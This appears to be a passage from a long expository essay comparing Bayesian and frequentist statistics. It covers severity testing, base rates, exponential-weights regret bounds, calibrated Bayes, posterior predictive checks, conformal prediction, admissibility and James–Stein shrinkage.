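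A Bayesian can reply that a hypothesis found by searching deserves a low prior, or that all 20 outcomes belong in the analysis. Steinhardt, in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, doubts that this helps much in practice, because researchers often discard the other hypotheses or never write them down. But without a record of them, nobody can calculate the severity correctly either. Mayo's account at least makes the search relevant to the evidence, which gives researchers a reason to report it.

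### A severe test of an unlikely claim

The main Bayesian objection is that a claim can pass a severe test and still be almost certainly false. The philosopher Colin Howson raised it against Mayo with a medical example, which *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier, 2025) examines. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test for it is wrong 5% of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who don't. Among 100,000 people, 95 of the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do 4,995 of the 99,900 without it. Only about 2% of those who test positive have the disease. Yet for any one of them, the claim that they are ill has passed a severe test, because the result would have been negative 95% of the time if they didn't have the disease.

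Mayo answers that a frequentist wouldn't use a hypothesis test here. The patient is a random draw from a population with a known rate of disease, so the frequentist applies Bayes' theorem like anyone else. Dethier thinks this reply is correct, and finds the same distinction in Fisher, Neyman, Pearson and modern textbooks. Neyman's 1977 paper gives a similar example of a clinic that measures blood sugar in thousands of patients. Neyman would have used the distribution of the true values as a prior if anyone had known it.

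The reply only partly solves the problem, because base rates affect results even when nobody knows them. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs at the 5% level, 900 of the drugs are useless, and each test of a useful drug has a 50% chance of detecting the effect. The companies will announce about 45 false successes and 50 real ones. The type I error rate is 5%, as promised, but nearly half of the announced successes are false. A frequentist can fairly say that nobody knew 900 of the drugs were useless, but anyone deciding whether to believe an announcement still has to guess how many were.

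The philosopher Peter Achinstein put the objection more carefully, arguing that error rates aren't posterior probabilities and that people want a good reason to believe the hypothesis. Mayo replies that scientists want to know how well a hypothesis has been probed. Dethier thinks Mayo has more support than her critics realize. Someone who buys one of 10,000 lottery tickets can be almost certain that it will lose, but many philosophers would deny that he knows it will, since he would believe the same thing if he held the winner. Error rates measure whether a conclusion would have been different if the truth had been different. If knowledge requires conclusions to depend on the truth in this way, people care about more than a high posterior probability.

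Mayo also has an example meant as an objection to Bayesian methods. Isaac comes from a poor town where only one resident in 1,000 is ready for college, and he passes a readiness test with 5% error rates. If a Bayesian uses the town's rate as the prior, Isaac's chance of being ready is still only about 2%. Dethier adds that judging Isaac by his town is disturbing because where Americans live is often a good guide to their race. He expects the example to persuade only people who already like frequentist methods. A Bayesian doesn't have to use the town's rate, especially if Isaac differs from his neighbors in ways that matter. But if the rate does hold among students like him, a college that admits everyone from the town who passes will find that most of them aren't ready.

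### Betting on the advice of a billion people

Error rates and severities both depend on the model. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019) collects reviews of Mayo's 2018 book, including one by the statistician Christian Hennig. He likes the idea of severity and agrees with Mayo that analysts should test their assumptions, but he points out that data can't rule out every way a model might fail. For example, observations could depend on each other in some irregular pattern that no test is designed to find.

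Some guarantees need no probability model. Steinhardt gives the example of a gambler who bets on horses after seeing how other people have bet. In each of T races, she divides her stake among N of these other bettors, or "experts", and bets each share the way that expert did. After the race she learns every expert's loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, and her own loss is the average of theirs, weighted by her shares. Her regret is her total loss over all the races minus the total loss of the expert who did best overall. She wants her regret to be small whatever the results and whatever the experts bet. *The exponentially weighted average forecaster in geodesic spaces of non-positive curvature* (2020) starts from this requirement.

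She can't do this by always copying the expert with the best record so far. With two experts, a malicious opponent could arrange for the current leader to lose every race and the other expert to win. She would lose all T races, while the better of the two experts would lose at most half. The exponential-weights algorithm avoids this trap by changing her shares gradually:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
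2. In each race, divide the stake in proportion to the weights.
3. After the race, multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η (eta) is a positive number that sets how quickly she reacts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next race.

Here is a short run with three experts and η = 0.5, so that an expert who loses 1 keeps about 61% of the weight:

| Race | Shares of A, B and C | Losses of A, B and C | Her loss |
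|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.27, 0.27 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.23 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.62 |

Her total loss is 2.01 and the best expert, A, has lost 1, so her regret is 1.01. She now gives A about half of her stake.

To prove a general bound, we follow W, the sum of all the weights. It starts at N. After T races, an expert's weight is exp(−η × that expert's total loss), so W is at least exp(−ηB), where B is the best expert's total loss. W also can't be too large. Each race multiplies it by the average of exp(−η × loss), weighted by her shares. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, puts that average at no more than exp(−η × her loss + η²/8). If her total loss is A, then after T races W is at most N·exp(−ηA + Tη²/8). Since exp(−ηB) can't exceed this, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

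A − B ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8.

With a small η she is slow to abandon bad experts, and with a large one she overreacts to single races. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). If she doesn't know T in advance, she can lower η as she goes and accept a somewhat larger bound.

The bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand experts to a billion multiplies it by √3, or about 1.7. With a billion experts, her average regret per race is at most about 0.10 after 1,000 races and 0.03 after 10,000. The bound holds even if the experts copy each other and somebody who wants her to lose fixes the races.

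Steinhardt calls this the most important point in his essay, because people often say that frequentist methods work only if the model is correct or the observations are independent and identically distributed. Here the learner assumes neither. She will do almost as well as the best expert, so she will do well if at least one expert is good. He describes the Bayesian counterpart as a guarantee of doing at least as well as any other method if the data come from the prior, a condition he thinks very rarely holds. Bayesian methods often work well anyway, so he suspects they rely on some other assumption that nobody has stated.

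### When the algorithm is Bayes' theorem

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Suppose that each expert gives probabilities for the outcomes, the learner forecasts with the weighted average of those probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If η is 1, exp(−loss) equals that probability, so step 3 multiplies each expert's weight by the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome. Steinhardt himself notes that this is Bayes' theorem, with the starting weights as the prior.

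The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so the proof above doesn't apply, but a simpler one gives a better result. With equal starting weights, the probability that the learner gives to the whole sequence of outcomes is the average of the experts' probabilities for it. This average is at least 1/N times the best expert's probability, so her total regret never exceeds ln N, however many rounds she plays. With a billion experts, the limit is about 20.7.

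Bayesian updating thus has a guarantee that holds for every data sequence, even if every expert is wrong. I think the remaining difference between the two sides is that they can run the same calculation but trust it for different reasons. A Bayesian may read each expert's weight as the probability that the expert is the true one, while someone who relies on the regret bound doesn't need any of them to be true.

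The frequentist also needs something like a prior. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) and *MetaCURL* (2024) apply the algorithm in economics and machine learning, respectively, and both allow a prior over the experts. If an expert starts with a share s of the total weight, the same proof limits the learner's regret against that expert to ln(1/s)/η + Tη/8. She can include infinitely many experts, such as every possible computer program, as long as their shares add up to 1. A poor choice of shares can increase her loss, but only by a limited amount. Under logarithmic loss, if the best expert starts with a share of one in a million, her total loss is at most 13.8 higher than that expert's.

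For other kinds of loss, the algorithm isn't ordinary Bayesian updating. For example, if the experts only name horses, they supply no probabilities to put into Bayes' theorem. The best η also depends on how many races she plans to bet on. With a billion experts, it is 0.41 for 1,000 races and 0.13 for 10,000.

### What low regret leaves out

A learner can have low regret and still do badly. If the best of a billion experts loses 0.6 per race, the learner may lose 0.7 per race over 1,000 races without breaking the bound. Adding experts raises the bound only slightly, but it doesn't help unless some of them predict the races well.

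The blog post *adversarial bandit is not statistics problem* objects that Steinhardt has changed the subject, because choosing actions against an adversary belongs to game theory. The objection is partly fair, since the algorithm doesn't explain why horses win or help a scientist estimate θ. But prediction is a large part of what people use statistics for, and the example refutes the claim that every frequentist guarantee needs a probability model.

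Conditions may also change, so that no single expert does well throughout. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) therefore compares the learner with a strategy that switches between experts. If she knows a limit C on the number of switches, her regret over n rounds grows roughly as √((C + 1)n), times logarithmic factors. Her average regret still shrinks toward zero if switches are rare, but not if the best expert changes every few rounds.

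These bounds cover only rounds in which the learner sees the losses and updates her weights, so they don't apply if she stops updating and uses her current weights somewhere new. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notes, *Low-Regret Learning*, cite a result by Alekh Agarwal and John Duchi on when a low-regret learner will also do nearly as well as the best rival on future data. They assume that the source of the data is stable enough that observations far apart in time are nearly independent. So the learner again needs an assumption about how the data arise if she wants to rely on a past record.

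The losses must also have a known limit. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem for losses of up to any fixed size, and if the loss in a single round can reach 1,000 instead of 1, the best bound becomes 1,000 times larger. This matters for Yudkowsky's smile-producing AI, which behaves well until it becomes powerful. Its record would be excellent until then, and the learner might have no later rounds in which to recover.

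## Positions that combine priors and error rates

A statistician can use a prior to produce an answer and an error rate to judge it. George Box (1980), Donald Rubin (1984) and Roderick Little (2006) each defended a version of this approach, which statisticians now call calibrated Bayes. The analyst chooses a prior and a model, derives the posterior, and then asks how often such answers would be right over many uses. The prior is part of the reason these data lead to this answer, and checking how often such answers would be right should reveal a misleading prior or model.

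### Why the average over the prior comes out right

In the single-reading example, the 95% credible intervals were right 95% of the time when θ came from the prior. The same is true for any prior. Suppose a computer repeats these steps many times: it draws θ from the prior, generates a data set from the model, and computes the interval. Among the cases that produced a particular data set, the values of θ follow the posterior for that data set, so 95% of them lie in the interval. This is true for every data set, so the intervals are also right 95% of the time overall.

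This doesn't show whether the prior is good. The computer drew θ from the same prior that the analysis used, so every prior passes, including absurd ones. Suppose an engineer is nearly sure that a bridge can carry about 500 tonnes, when it can really carry 300. Her intervals will contain 95% of the simulated limits but miss the real one, unless she has enough data to outweigh her prior. Similarly, Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster must be certain that her own probabilities will be calibrated in the long run, whatever her prior is.

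In *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) show that a 95% credible interval need not contain θ 95% of the time if θ comes from a distribution other than the analyst's prior, because the values of θ behind a given data set then no longer follow the analyst's posterior. A useful check therefore has to take θ from somewhere other than the prior, or compare the model with real data.

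### Checking a model against its own predictions

Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend comparing the model with real data through posterior predictive checks, which work as follows:

1. Draw a set of parameter values from the posterior.
2. Use the model to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Repeat this many times, and compare the simulated data sets with the real one, either by eye or through a summary such as the largest observation.

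If the real data look unlike nearly all the simulations, something is wrong with the prior or the model.

Their main example concerns income and voting in the United States. Gelman and his colleagues had survey responses from voters in five income categories, coded as x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their first model gave the probability of voting Republican as logit⁻¹(a + bx), where logit⁻¹ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The intercept a varied by state, so Utah could be more Republican than California. The slope b was the same everywhere, so under this model income had the same effect on voting in every state, on the logit scale.

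The researchers plotted the average responses in each state against the fitted curves, and they didn't match. They then let the slope vary by state as well. In the new model, rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they wanted to include ethnic groups, but the second model failed too, so they added curves that could bend and change direction.

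Updating the first model on more data would never have revealed the pattern, because the model gave every state the same slope whatever its parameter values. A Bayesian might answer that the researchers should have included both models in the prior from the start and used the data to compare them. Gelman and Shalizi reply that there are always models the researchers haven't thought of. Adding a hypothesis of "none of the above" doesn't help much, because nobody knows what data to expect under it. They add that details of a prior that barely affect the estimates within a model can greatly change the model's posterior probability.

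Gelman and Shalizi treat a prior as one of the model's assumptions, which doesn't have to match anyone's beliefs. Most statisticians think their models are false, so a prior that matched their beliefs would give the whole range of θ probability 0. Gelman and Shalizi use the prior to make estimates more stable, and they keep or change it depending on how the model's predictions compare with the data. The Dutch book and Savage arguments justify a prior as a statement of belief, so they give little support to a prior used this way.

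A common objection is that a posterior predictive check uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. This affects even the example with a single reading X and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose X = 4. Before the reading, the prior and the model together imply that readings vary around 0 with variance 2, so a reading of at least 4 has a probability of about 0.2%. Box's check, which compares the data with these predictions, would show a clear conflict. After the reading, the posterior mean is 2, and the model predicts new readings around 2 with variance 1.5. A reading of at least 4 now has a probability of about 5%, so it seems much less surprising. With a flat prior, this probability is 50% whatever X is, so the posterior predictive check can never fail.

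Gelman and Shalizi treat this as a dispute about power and don't try to settle it. They note that everyone in the dispute wants a way to reject a model without having to name a rival. They also note that the 5% is a legitimate posterior probability, the chance that a replicated data set would be more extreme than the real one. That answers the charge that the number is meaningless, but a model can still pass because it has adapted to the data. They accept that passing a check is weak evidence for a model unless a false model would probably have failed it, which is Mayo's idea of severity. In the voting example, using the same data to fit and check the model did little harm, because a single slope could not adapt to fifty different states. Checking the model on data not used to fit it avoids the problem.

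### Producing inferences and evaluating them

In March 2026, in *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, Gelman described Bayesian statistics as a framework for producing inferences and frequentist statistics as a framework for evaluating them, an idea he credits to Rubin. If so, the two are compatible. A statistician can derive an interval from a prior and then study its coverage, or take a method with no prior and ask what prior would roughly reproduce it. Gelman thinks comparing methods requires looking at their frequency properties, at least implicitly.

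He doesn't accept every frequentist standard, though. For example, he dislikes the classical corrections for testing many hypotheses at once, because they guard against the possibility that every effect is exactly zero, which he considers generally irrelevant.

Several readers objected to the division of labor. One pointed out that frequentists also make inferences, such as confidence intervals, which they construct without a prior. Gelman's textbook discusses intervals that come purely from sampling theory. Gelman had conceded that one can "sometimes" build such methods, but they are much more common than that word suggests. Christian Hennig added that evaluation can be Bayesian, since one can judge any method by its average performance over a population of parameter values.

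A reader named Ram thought the formula hid the real disagreement. In his view, frequentists care about properties that hold at every value of θ, such as worst-case coverage, and Bayesians need not. In some hard cases no Bayesian method has the property a frequentist wants, and the analyst must decide whether having that property or using a Bayesian method matters more. In reply, Gelman defined frequentist evaluation more broadly, as any evaluation that assumes a probability distribution for the data. Such an evaluation could fix θ at one reasonable value, average over a distribution other than the prior, or assume a different model for the data. He agreed that a Bayesian can ignore the worst case and said he does so himself.

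Gelman's definition makes it easier for Bayesians to accept frequentist evaluation, but it doesn't settle which values of θ should count. The two sides disagreed about this in the case of the single reading.

Ram also offered a method that he thought had no Bayesian counterpart. In a randomized trial, analysts can adjust for patients' characteristics with a linear regression and get a valid large-sample interval for the average treatment effect even if the true relationship isn't linear, as long as their standard error doesn't rely on the linear model. Intervals from ordinary Bayesian linear regression don't keep their coverage in that situation, even with unlimited data. A reader named Daniel accepted that randomization makes such guarantees legitimate, but he thought the average effect of one fixed dose was often the wrong thing to estimate for a doctor choosing a dose for one patient.

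Daniel's broader complaint was about events that nobody can repeat. In his example, someone pours an unmeasured amount of fuel into a generator, runs it during a power cut and later wants to know how much fuel there was. She might estimate it from the power output and the temperature, but that fuel is gone, so Daniel sees no frequency involved. Gelman answered that a frequency calculation is only a probability model and doesn't require real repetition, just as Bayes' theorem doesn't require anyone to bet. This is a fair reply about the mathematics, but the analyst still has to decide which imagined repetitions are relevant to the fuel, and the facts about the generator don't determine that choice.

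### Repairing credible intervals

If an evaluation shows that credible intervals miss the parameter θ too often, the analyst can look for a better prior or adjust the intervals. Liu, Williams and Hannig prefer to adjust the intervals when researchers choose priors for convenience, which they say is common in psychology. Like Neyman, they reason that an analyst whose intervals have 95% coverage at every value of θ doesn't need to know the true distribution of θ, although she still needs the right model for the data.

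The basic procedure tests every candidate value of θ. For each candidate, the computer simulates data sets from the model and records how often the Bayesian estimate lands at least as far from that candidate as the actual estimate did. The calibrated 95% interval keeps the candidates for which this happens at least 5% of the time. With many parameters, the computer has to search along the edge of the credible region for the candidate that is hardest to rule out. Liu and colleagues developed an algorithm for this search.

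In the single-reading example, the calibrated interval has 95% coverage at every θ. When X = 0, it is ±1.65, shorter than the usual ±1.96, which ignores the prior. When X = 4, it runs from 0.78 to 5.65, longer than the usual interval from 2.04 to 5.96. If the prior is right, its average width is about 3.4, compared with 2.8 for the credible interval and 3.9 for the usual one. The analyst therefore still gains from her prior, though less than she would without the coverage guarantee. If the prior is badly wrong, her interval is wider but still has 95% coverage.

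Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated data sets of 100 observations, in a regression where both the average outcome and its spread depend on other variables. In one scenario they drew the true coefficients from the prior, in another they drew them from different distributions, and in a third they fixed them. They ran 512 simulations of each condition and published the results as curves, but gave no single coverage figure.

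The ordinary posterior was reliable when the prior matched the true distribution. With ten variables and a mismatched prior, it ruled out the true values too often, especially in statements about all 20 parameters at once. In some conditions, a very wide prior, which many analysts would consider safe, did notably worse on these joint statements than a narrow one. The calibrated posterior was reliable in almost every case.

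A second study used a model that explains several test scores by one underlying factor. The ordinary posterior was mostly reliable but sometimes too cautious, and calibration made it more precise. Calibration can therefore narrow intervals as well as widen them, and standard Bayesian practice is sometimes reliable without it.

Calibration can also change a conclusion. Liu and colleagues analyzed how depression scores related to fatalism, the belief that events are unavoidable, in 82 patients hospitalized for depression. The ordinary posterior gave strong evidence that the spread of the scores changed with fatalism, but after calibration the evidence was only moderate. They warn that such caution can reduce the power to detect real effects.

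Some methods correct a Bayesian analysis with other frequentist tools. In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as clinics or schools, to a treatment. Liu, Warren and colleagues (*Calibrated Bayes Analysis of Cluster-Randomized Trials*, 2026) fit a Bayesian model to data from such a trial and correct its predictions using each clinic's known chance of receiving the treatment. The corrected estimate approaches the true average effect as the number of clinics grows, even if the model is wrong. But the usual posterior interval can be too narrow because it leaves out how much the estimate would vary across different samples of clinics. Liu and colleagues therefore resample the clinics at random, recompute the estimate for each new sample, and add the variance of those estimates to the posterior variance.

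Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position*, argue that Bayesian uncertainty is never automatically reliable. They regard a posterior as a set of weights for combining models and would trust its intervals only after checking them against data. In their simulation, they fitted a linear model with 20 coefficients to only 30 observations. The true coefficients came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They tried 21 priors with variance 2 and means from −10 to 10, and measured how often the 90% intervals for new outcomes contained those outcomes.

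The ordinary Bayesian intervals never reached 90% coverage, and their coverage fell to about 50% when the prior mean was far from 0. Melev and Kauermann then took another 30 observations and widened the intervals until they contained 90% of those. This restored coverage for prior means between −5 and 5. The intervals widened most where the prior conflicted with the data. For more extreme priors, the simulation couldn't produce values far enough from the predictions, and coverage fell again. When the researchers also left an important variable out of the model, neither method reached 90%, though the widened intervals came closer.

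The study shows how much damage a badly placed prior can do when data are scarce, but that doesn't explain the coverage shortfall near 0. A prior with mean 0 and variance 2 is slightly too wide for coefficients with variance 1, so exact 90% intervals should cover a little more than 90%. The numerical approximation or the small number of runs (ten per prior) may explain the shortfall.

### Conformal prediction

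Conformal prediction turns the idea of widening intervals on held-out data into an exact guarantee. It doesn't need a correct prior or a correct model. Suppose a hospital wants 90% intervals for how long patients will stay. In the simplest version, the statistician does the following:

1. Split the past patients into two groups, and use one group to fit any prediction method, Bayesian or not.
2. Predict the stay of each patient in the other group, and record the size of the error. These errors are the held-out scores.
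3. Sort the n held-out scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus that score.

With 19 held-out patients, step 3 gives the 18th smallest error. If that error is 3.2 days and the prediction for a new patient is 6 days, the interval is 2.8 to 9.2 days.

The guarantee requires that the patients be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. The interval contains the true length of stay if that error is one of the 18 smallest, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. A poor prediction method would still get 90% coverage, but its errors would be large and its intervals too wide to be useful. With fewer than nine held-out patients, position 0.9 × (n + 1) is beyond the largest error, so no finite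 interval is available.

In *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, Deliu and Liseo (2025) explain that the score can be the probability a Bayesian model gives to the outcome, instead of the size of the error. A more demanding version also refits the model for each possible value of the new outcome, which avoids splitting the data. They describe a theorem by Peter Hoff showing that, for a broad class of models, this version gives the smallest regions on average over the prior among prediction methods that cover the new outcome at least as often, whatever the truth is. The prior therefore affects the size of the region but not its coverage.

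Deliu and Liseo compared ordinary Bayesian intervals with conformal ones on 20 observations, each a count of successes in 20 trials with a true success rate of 0.7. With a standard noninformative prior, the ordinary intervals met the 90% coverage target, and the conformal ones had no clear advantage. With strong priors, the ordinary intervals' coverage fell below 90%, while the conformal intervals' coverage stayed above it. The conformal intervals were shortest when the prior mean was near 0.7 and widened as it moved away.

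The 90% is an average over patients. If nine in ten patients are routine cases with 98% coverage, the remaining tenth could have coverage of only 18% and the average would still be 90%, the same problem as with the precise and crude instruments. Deliu and Liseo report that no method can guarantee 90% for every kind of patient without either stronger assumptions or intervals of unlimited length, though good scores can come closer. Statisticians can calibrate separately within each group, but only if each group has enough past cases. Exchangeability fails if the hospital changes how it treats patients, or if the new patient comes from a different hospital. The guarantee is about the next outcome, so a scientist who wants to know θ needs another method.

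### Steinhardt's rule

Jacob Steinhardt combines the two schools by choosing between them case by case. He would use Bayesian methods when a good prior is available and good average performance is enough, and frequentist methods otherwise. An online shop that sets thousands of prices can make up for a few large mistakes if the rest go well, but an engineer who approves one dam has no other decisions to offset a failure.

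It is hard to tell whether a prior is good. An analyst with records of similar problems can compare the prior with them, but this may take many records. Suppose the prior gives θ a variance of 1 but the true variance is 3, the point at which the Bayes estimate stops being better than the raw reading. The prior then implies that readings have variance 2, but they have variance 4. A 5% test for excess variance would detect the mismatch only about 17% of the time with one past reading, 52% with ten and 86% with thirty. A physicist who measures a single constant has no comparable cases, so she could rely on a prior this poor without finding out.

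The rule is therefore easiest to apply where the two schools hardly disagree, as in Neyman's clinic, which has records of thousands of patients. Without such records, a "good" prior can only mean a well-informed belief, and the rule depends on a judgment that the two schools make differently. Many analysts try several priors to see whether the conclusion changes. According to *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, this can be inconclusive, because some extreme prior will nearly always overturn a result and analysts usually try only a few.

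How good a prior must be also depends on what the analyst uses it for. When the true variance is nearly 3, the prior with variance 1 is still good enough for estimates, but its intervals already miss the true value too often. So the rule might favor the Bayesian estimate and the frequentist interval in the same problem.

Calibrated and conformal intervals reduce the need to choose between priors and guaranteed error rates, because an analyst who is unsure about her prior can use it to shorten her intervals without making their coverage depend on it. She should probably use these intervals whenever a miss would be serious and she has few past cases to check the prior against. If she has many records and they agree with the prior, the extra width compared with a Bayesian interval has little benefit.

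Steinhardt's fallback has a similar weakness, because many frequentist guarantees depend on a model that also needs checking. If the readings have variance 4, θ may vary more than the prior allows, or θ may have variance 1 and the instrument's errors variance 3. In the first case the interval X ± 1.96 keeps its 95% coverage, but in the second it covers θ only about 74% of the time. If everything is normally distributed, single readings of different parts can't distinguish these cases, however many are taken. Measuring some parts twice would distinguish them, because the difference between two readings of the same part depends only on the instrument's errors.

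## What the optimality theorems prove

Bayesians and frequentists both have proofs that their methods are optimal. On the Bayesian side, *Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2015) shows that a statistician can find the method with the lowest risk averaged over her prior by choosing, for each data set, the answer with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. With squared error, that answer is the posterior mean, which is X/2 in the single-reading example. If the prior is right, no other method does better on average.

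In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved a result about admissible methods, which are those that no other method dominates. His result doesn't require the prior to be right.

### Sun, rain and a forecast

*Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods*, a set of lecture notes from Simon Fraser University, uses the example of a commuter who doesn't know whether it will rain. Biking costs her 0 in sun and 8 in rain, public transit costs 2 in sun and 5 in rain, driving costs 5 in sun and 3 in rain, and staying home costs 25 either way. Suppose she has a forecast that is right on 80% of sunny days and 80% of rainy ones. A method tells her what to do after each forecast, and its risk is its average cost in each kind of weather. If she bikes when the forecast is sun and drives when it is rain, her average cost is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 on sunny days and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4 on rainy days.

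| Method | Risk if sunny | Risk if rainy | Prior probability of rain for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bike | 0 | 8 | below 14% |
| Bike if the forecast is sun, transit if rain | 0.4 | 5.6 | 14% to 27% |
| Bike if sun, drive if rain | 1 | 4 | 27% to 73% |
| Transit if sun, drive if rain | 2.6 | 3.4 | 73% to 86% |
| Always drive | 5 | 3 | above 86% |
| Always take transit | 2 | 5 | none |

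Each method is a point on a graph, with its sunny risk on the horizontal axis and its rainy risk on the vertical axis. Better methods lie toward the lower left. The commuter can also toss a coin to choose between two methods, which gives her a point on the line between them, so the points she can reach fill a convex region. Always taking transit, at (2, 5), is inadmissible because (1, 4) is lower and further left. The other five methods are corners on the region's lower-left edge.

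A prior here is a probability of rain. If it is 50%, all points with the same average cost lie on a line that slopes down at 45 degrees. As this line moves up from the lower left, it first touches the region at (1, 4), so the Bayes method is to bike or drive according to the forecast. A different probability of rain tilts the line and can change where it first touches. Every point on the lower-left edge is a first point of contact for some probability of rain. Wald's complete class theorem extends this to any finite number of parameter values, so every admissible method minimizes a weighted average of the risks, and the weights are a prior.

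To see why, take an admissible point. No reachable point lies below and to the left of it. That empty quarter of the plane and the region of reachable points are both convex, so a straight line fits between them, and its slope gives the weights. Conversely, a Bayes method is admissible if its prior gives both kinds of weather some probability, because a method that was at least as good in both and better in one would have a lower average loss under that prior.

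It matters that the prior gives every weather some probability. Suppose the commuter could carry a raincoat that lowers her loss from biking in the rain from 8 to 7 and changes nothing in sunshine. If she is certain of sunshine, she expects the same loss with or without the coat, so biking without it is a Bayes method for her prior, even though it is inadmissible. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) adds that when the edge of the region is curved, the only prior for which an admissible method is Bayes may give some parameter values zero probability.

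### When the parameter can be any number

The match between admissible and Bayesian methods can break down if the parameter can take infinitely many values. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives the example of a single normal reading X with mean θ. The raw reading is admissible, but it isn't the Bayes estimate for any prior. If θ² averages v under the prior, then multiplying X by v/(v + 1) gives an average risk of v/(v + 1), which is below the raw reading's risk of 1, so X isn't the Bayes estimate for that prior. (Priors under which θ² has no finite average need a separate argument, with the same result.) The multiplier is 0.99 when v is 100 and 0.9999 when v is 10,000, so X is the limit of a sequence of Bayes estimates.

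Wald and later statisticians proved that, under certain conditions, every admissible method is such a limit. A flat prior over the whole number line also gives X, but it isn't really a probability distribution because its total weight is infinite. Duanmu and Roy note that these "improper" priors can lead to paradoxes. For instance, a person's overall probability for a claim can fall outside the range of probabilities she would have after each possible observation.

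A limit of Bayes methods can also be inadmissible, and the best-known case is one that almost everybody would have considered safe.

### Ten readings at once

Suppose ten instruments each measure a different quantity once, with normally distributed error of variance 1, and the loss is the total squared error. Using the raw readings as estimates gives a total risk of 10. In 1956 Charles Stein proved that such estimates are inadmissible whenever there are three or more normal means to estimate.

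We can see roughly why by multiplying all ten readings by the same factor c. If T is the sum of the squared true values, the total risk is 10c² + (1 − c)²T, which is smallest when c = 1 − 10/(T + 10). T is unknown, but the sum of the squared readings, S, averages T + 10, so we can use S to estimate how much to shrink. In 1961, Willard James and Stein proposed the factor 1 − (k − 2)/S for k readings, which is 1 − 8/S for ten. They proved that for three or more readings this estimator has a lower total risk than the raw readings, whatever the true values are. With one or two readings, S gives too rough an estimate of T, and the raw readings are admissible.

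If all ten true values are 0, the James–Stein estimator has a total risk of 2, against 10 for the raw readings. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives a formula by which its risk is at most 6.4 when T is 10 and 9.94 when T is 1,000, so the gain almost vanishes when the true values are far from 0. A statistician can shrink toward any other guess, and the gain is largest when that guess is close to the true values.

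A prior can also shrink estimates, but whether that helps a Bayesian depends on the prior. A flat prior on each of the ten means gives back the raw readings, so a Bayesian who chooses flat priors out of caution ends up with an inadmissible method. A proper prior avoids this problem. If she gives each mean a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, she halves every reading, and her total risk averages 5 if the prior is right, against 6 for James–Stein. But if every true value is 10, her total risk is 252.5, while the James–Stein risk stays below 10.

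Efron and Morris used the method to predict the batting averages of 18 major league players for the rest of the 1970 season from their averages after their first 45 times at bat. Here they shrank each player's average toward the group's average, which requires at least four players, and kept only about 21% of the distance between the two.

| Player | First 45 at bats | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
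|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

On a scale that gives each early average a variance of about 1, the total squared error was 17.56 for the early averages and 5.01 for the James–Stein estimates, which were more accurate for 15 of the 18 players. The data are from real players, but Efron and Morris call the exercise contrived. It suits the method because major league batters have fairly similar abilities. Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, a known exceptional hitter, and he was one of the three players for whom the James–Stein estimate was worse.

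James and Stein's guarantee covers the total risk, not the risk of each estimate. With 18 players, the risk for a single player can be as high as 4.60 times that of his raw average. Efron and Morris therefore tried limiting how far any estimate could move from the raw average. One version cut the maximum risk for a single player to 1.52 times that of his raw average while keeping 80% of the expected savings, and estimated Clemente's average at .351. Its total error on these data was somewhat larger than the James-Stein estimator's.

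The quantities don't have to be related. Vassend and colleagues describe a later example in which Efron and Morris add the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the data on the 18 batters. If 40% of the sampled cars are foreign, the statistician shrinks 40% toward the overall average of about 27%. If she had counted domestic cars instead, she would have shrunk 60% toward nearly the same number. Either choice lowers her expected total error, but the two estimates wouldn't add up to 100%.

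Vassend and colleagues conclude that the right estimate depends on whether someone wants to minimize her error over the whole collection or in each problem separately. This conflicts with the kind of Bayesianism in which a person's prior is her honest belief. If she believes that cars and batting have nothing to do with each other, her estimate for cars in Chicago won't change when she learns about Clemente's batting. She can adopt a prior that links them because it lowers her total error, but then the prior no longer describes what she believes.

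### Priors with infinitesimal weights

Duanmu and Roy repaired Wald's theorem for infinitely many parameter values by using nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. There, a normal prior for θ can have an infinitely large variance v and still be a probability distribution. The raw reading's average risk then exceeds the Bayes estimate's by 1/(v + 1), which is infinitesimal.

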